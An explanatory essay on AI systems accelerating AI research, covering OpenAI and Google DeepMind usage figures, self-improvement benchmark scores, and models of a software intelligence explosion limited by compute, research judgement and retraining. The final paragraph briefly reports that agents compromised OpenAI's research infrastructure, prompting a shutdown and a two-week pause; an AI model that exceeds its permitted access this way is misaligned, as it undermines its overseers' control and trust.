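In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT‑5.3‑Codex, a coding model that it described as "instrumental in creating itself". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), researchers used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training run, track patterns throughout training and propose fixes. Engineers used them to improve the model's scaffold and trace bugs affecting users. During the launch, the model also adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic rose and fell.

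This work was useful, and some of it fed back into the same model within a single development cycle, but none of it involved choosing the network's design or deciding what the model should learn. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) calls headlines such as "Codex built itself" an overstatement and points out that other software companies already use AI for similar jobs.

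By July, OpenAI was measuring this kind of ability with its recursive self-improvement (RSI) Index, which combines tests based on the company's own research work, such as finding faults in research systems, speeding up kernels and improving another model. The table shows the results, in percentages, from OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) for the flagship model Sol, the cheaper Terra and the older GPT-5.5.

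| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | 50.0 | 67.8 | 68.3 |
| Writing kernels (KernelGen) | 29.3 | 49.2 | 61.1 |
| NanoGPT | 2.65 | 14.5 | 9.69 |
| PostTrainBench Lite | 38.8 | 51.5 | 50.3 |
| RSI Index | 41.7 | 56.3 | 57.9 |

The plain average of Sol's four scores is about 47%, ten points below its index, so the index must include other tests or give some of these more weight. Terra beat Sol on two of the four, which suggests that small differences are mostly noise. Sol's 16.2-point lead over GPT-5.5 is much too consistent to be noise. Still, a 16-point rise doesn't correspond to any particular increase in research speed. Both new models did worst on NanoGPT.

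OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a model meets that threshold if it helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

Use of the models grew much faster than their scores. Over the six months before the release, the share of research computing power that went to running coding models inside OpenAI grew 100-fold, and agents' token use there grew about 22-fold. These figures show how much the company uses AI assistance, and heavy use can help research only a little. OpenAI notes that the figures don't measure research progress on their own.

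On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of creating an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for a system that completes clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including work that would take an experienced researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, also under human supervision.

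By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organization. A workday here is eight hours, so the ratio is roughly what the company would get if each employee kept one agent running around the clock. An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio doesn't show that agents do three-quarters of the research. At OpenAI's public prices, the median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 worth a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

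OpenAI also found that, over the six months to July, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An agent that needs help on tasks of this length is still useful, but it can't work alone on a project that lasts months. Use of the agents grew between January and August in every kind of research work that OpenAI tracked, but high-level planning remained a very small fraction of what they wrote.

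OpenAI's researchers also ask each other for help less often. Several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then, so the agents may account for only part of the increase.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

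Google's engineers have adopted AI about as thoroughly. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, the AI-written share of new code across all of Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025, and then to 75%. One complicated code migration took a sixth of the time similar work had taken a year earlier.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that there has been no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some parts of the process are becoming automated while people remain involved.

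The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) gives two figures from the Argon report that help explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process. Code changes with roughly 75% AI involvement rose from 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. If an engineer has to return to a change several times, the model may save a lot of typing but only slightly shorten the time until the change is ready.

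In November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, and Kavukcuoglu linked the faster schedule to help from AI. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said on the lab's podcast that agents now control part of the computing power for developing the next Gemini models and use it to run experiments. This goes further than writing code, since the agents have to decide which experiments are worth running. Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that the lab is still far from a complete loop without people.

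The two accounts could both be true. Improvements usually get harder to find over time, so AI could be making a major contribution by keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. The lab may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. But four releases from one family in five weeks are weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Google hasn't disclosed how much computing power the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement came from automated research. Without those numbers, the Argon report's finding of no significant acceleration is stronger evidence, since it covers the whole process and not only the release schedule.

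### When improvements speed up further improvements

If a lab's models double the speed of its research, progress may keep accelerating, speed up once and then hold the new pace, or slow down again as ideas become harder to find. The outcome depends on how much a given amount of research improves the models.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a measure from economics, r, to describe how research effort improves AI software. Software quality is how much ability a lab gets from a fixed amount of computing power, so if quality doubles, the lab can reach the same ability with half the computation. The value of r is the number of times software quality doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If r = 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If r = 0.5, effort has to quadruple before quality doubles.

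Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that its speed is proportional to the quality of its software. The time between doublings then follows in three steps:

1. To double software quality, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. The AI doing that research is twice as good as during the previous doubling, so it supplies effort twice as fast.
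3. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

With r = 2, the factor is 2^(−0.5), or about 0.71, so each doubling is quicker than the last. With r = 0.5, the factor is 2, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At r = 1, the extra difficulty and the extra speed cancel out, so every doubling takes the same time. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

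| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for the fifth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 16 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months |

AI helps with the research in every row, but only the last two rows show what I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Writers on AI now call it a software intelligence explosion when it needs no additional chips. Even with r above 1, it couldn't continue forever, because there must be a limit to how much ability a given amount of computation can yield.

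Eth and Davidson argue that past research has improved AI algorithms fast enough for this feedback loop to overcome diminishing returns, which means r could be above 1. Davidson's later work for Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, includes *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a middle value of 1.2. Its model also includes the immediate speedup from automating research and the distance to the limits of software. The paper estimates a chance of about 60% that an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about 20% that it would fit more than ten years into one.

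The range matters more than the middle value. If r is 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and progress soon almost stops. If r is 3.6, each doubling takes 0.61 times as long as the last. If values across the range are equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that r is above 1 is about 58%. One critic worried that readers would mistake the estimates' formal presentation for evidence, which is a fair concern because a precise-looking forecast can rest on inputs that are little more than guesses.

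It is also hard to measure r from history, because the labs' computing power and number of researchers have grown together over the past decade. Some of the better algorithms presumably came from larger experiments, so an estimate of r that attributes all the progress to research effort will be too high. Automated researchers would multiply research effort without adding chips.

### Limits from computing power

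*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains that research needs people or models to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. If one grows much faster, the other may limit the pace of research. A million automated researchers sharing enough chips for a thousand would spend much of their time waiting for results.

Economists often describe such a pair of inputs with this formula:

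pace of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L is the amount of thinking, C is the computing power for research, and both are 1 today. ρ (rho) measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, the two are complements, and no amount of one makes up for a fixed supply of the other.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a value of ρ = −0.2. At that value, if C stays at 1, research goes 2.8 times as fast when L rises to 10 and about 10 times as fast when L rises to 1,000. If L rises without limit, the first term vanishes and the pace approaches (½)^(−5) = 32, a ceiling that Forethought puts at about 30. A ceiling of this kind would end the acceleration, but at 30 times today's pace, ten years of software research would still fit into four months.

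A more negative ρ gives a much lower ceiling. At ρ = −1, the same formula caps the pace at twice today's. Forethought quotes Epoch AI's view that any acceleration could last only until computing power becomes the bottleneck, and that no good estimate exists of how strongly the two inputs depend on each other.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* is the main attempt to measure whether thinking can replace computing power in AI research, and it gives two conflicting answers. It uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In one version of its calculation, the two can replace each other, so automated researchers could keep accelerating on a fixed supply of chips. In another version, which accounts for the need for experiments to keep growing along with the largest models, the two are complements.

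Both answers have some merit. A good researcher can get by with fewer runs by designing them better and skipping those that are unlikely to work. Many of the agents in Prime Intellect's experiment did this by measuring the noise in their results. But an idea about very large models eventually has to be tested on a large model, however carefully it was thought out. Both answers might be right at different stages, with careful design saving a lot of computation at first and much less later.

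Computing power already limits the labs. OpenAI calls it a gating factor that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. In the week after OpenAI restricted a model called Astra in August 2026, the computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but work on other models took up about 85% of what this freed. Researchers evidently put spare computing power to use quickly, which fits the view that a larger number of automated researchers would soon be competing for it.

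*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* makes a reasonable case for experiments. A lab could give similar research teams very different amounts of computing power and compare what they achieve, or hold the computing power fixed and vary the number of agents. Either test would reveal more about ρ than another decade of company totals, because everything in those totals grows at once.

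### Limits from research judgement

The r model assumes that AI does all of the research. People still choose most of the directions, and this could hold back the rest of the work even if chips were unlimited. In Owen and Bye's test of invention, agents achieved at most 15% of the gain from a method that people had invented, which is one reason to expect such a limit.

Suppose setting directions takes 5% of a lab's working time and people can't do it any faster. If AI does the other 95% eight times as fast, the whole process speeds up by 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 ÷ 8), or about 5.9 times. If AI does that 95% instantly, the process speeds up 20 times, and better models can't raise that limit until they can also set good directions. This is Amdahl's law again. Anthropic applies it to its own organization, where staff now have more ideas, tools and early projects than they can pursue.

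A one-time sixfold or even twentyfold speedup would still be very large. Anthropic argues that its staff could reach something like this without any improvement in Claude's judgement, because researchers who no longer write code can spend nearly all their time directing Claude. This is plausible, though the twentieth research idea someone chooses to pursue in a week is likely to be worse than the first.

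Anthropic also thinks that judgement matters less often than its defenders suppose. Ideas as important as the transformer, the network design behind current language models, come years apart. In between, most progress comes from making something larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, which Claude now does well. Muon falls between those rare ideas and this routine work. It was an invention, but it came out of a contest built on small trials, the sort of work that agents can already do in large amounts.

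This argument has limits, because somebody has to decide what to make larger, and a wrong decision on a large run can waste months. Anthropic accepts that more data and computing power may not produce great research judgement, and lists this as one way progress could stall, though it thinks that unlikely. It expects AI to do most of the development work while people continue to choose the directions and judge the results.

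### Every generation needs a new run

A change to a program takes effect as soon as somebody runs the new version. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a child agent with a better editing tool could use that tool on its next task. But an agent that discovers a better optimizer doesn't benefit directly, because its own weights were trained with the old one. Only a newly trained model benefits, and Eth and Davidson note that training a leading model from scratch takes months.

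Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that retraining slows the acceleration without stopping it, though it warns that the work is rough. In a simple model where r = 2, the first doubling needs 12 months of research, and a training run follows each doubling, the outcome depends heavily on how long the runs take.

| Doubling | Research only (months) | With a 3-month run each time | With runs that shorten in step with the research |
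|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Total | 33.7 | 48.7 | 42.2 |

If every training run takes three months, no doubling can take less than that, however fast the research becomes. If the runs shorten as well, the whole process takes 25% longer but keeps accelerating. Forethought's theoretical analysis assumes that runs have become very short by the time an intelligence explosion starts. Its spreadsheet model starts with longer runs and produces a longer delay, as *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* acknowledges.

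A lab can shorten its training runs by accepting a less capable model. When a better recipe halves the computation needed to reach a given level of ability, the lab can train a model of that level in half the time, train a more capable one in the full time, or do something in between. Frequent short runs let each improvement reach the AI researchers sooner, but each generation improves by less. A lab in a race might well choose short runs, although it would have to interrupt its other uses of the chips more often.

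The older model can keep working on the next training recipe while the chips train its successor, so the delays may not simply add up as they do in the table. During those months, though, the lab still relies on the older model, which does research more slowly. Some improvements, such as fine-tuning and better scaffolds, don't need a training run from scratch, so a lab can improve its agents several times between one pre-training run and the next.

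Interruptions unrelated to computation also add to training time. On July 20, 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its models trained and brought it back with much tighter restrictions. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. A lab that trained a new generation every month would lose about half a cycle to such a pause.
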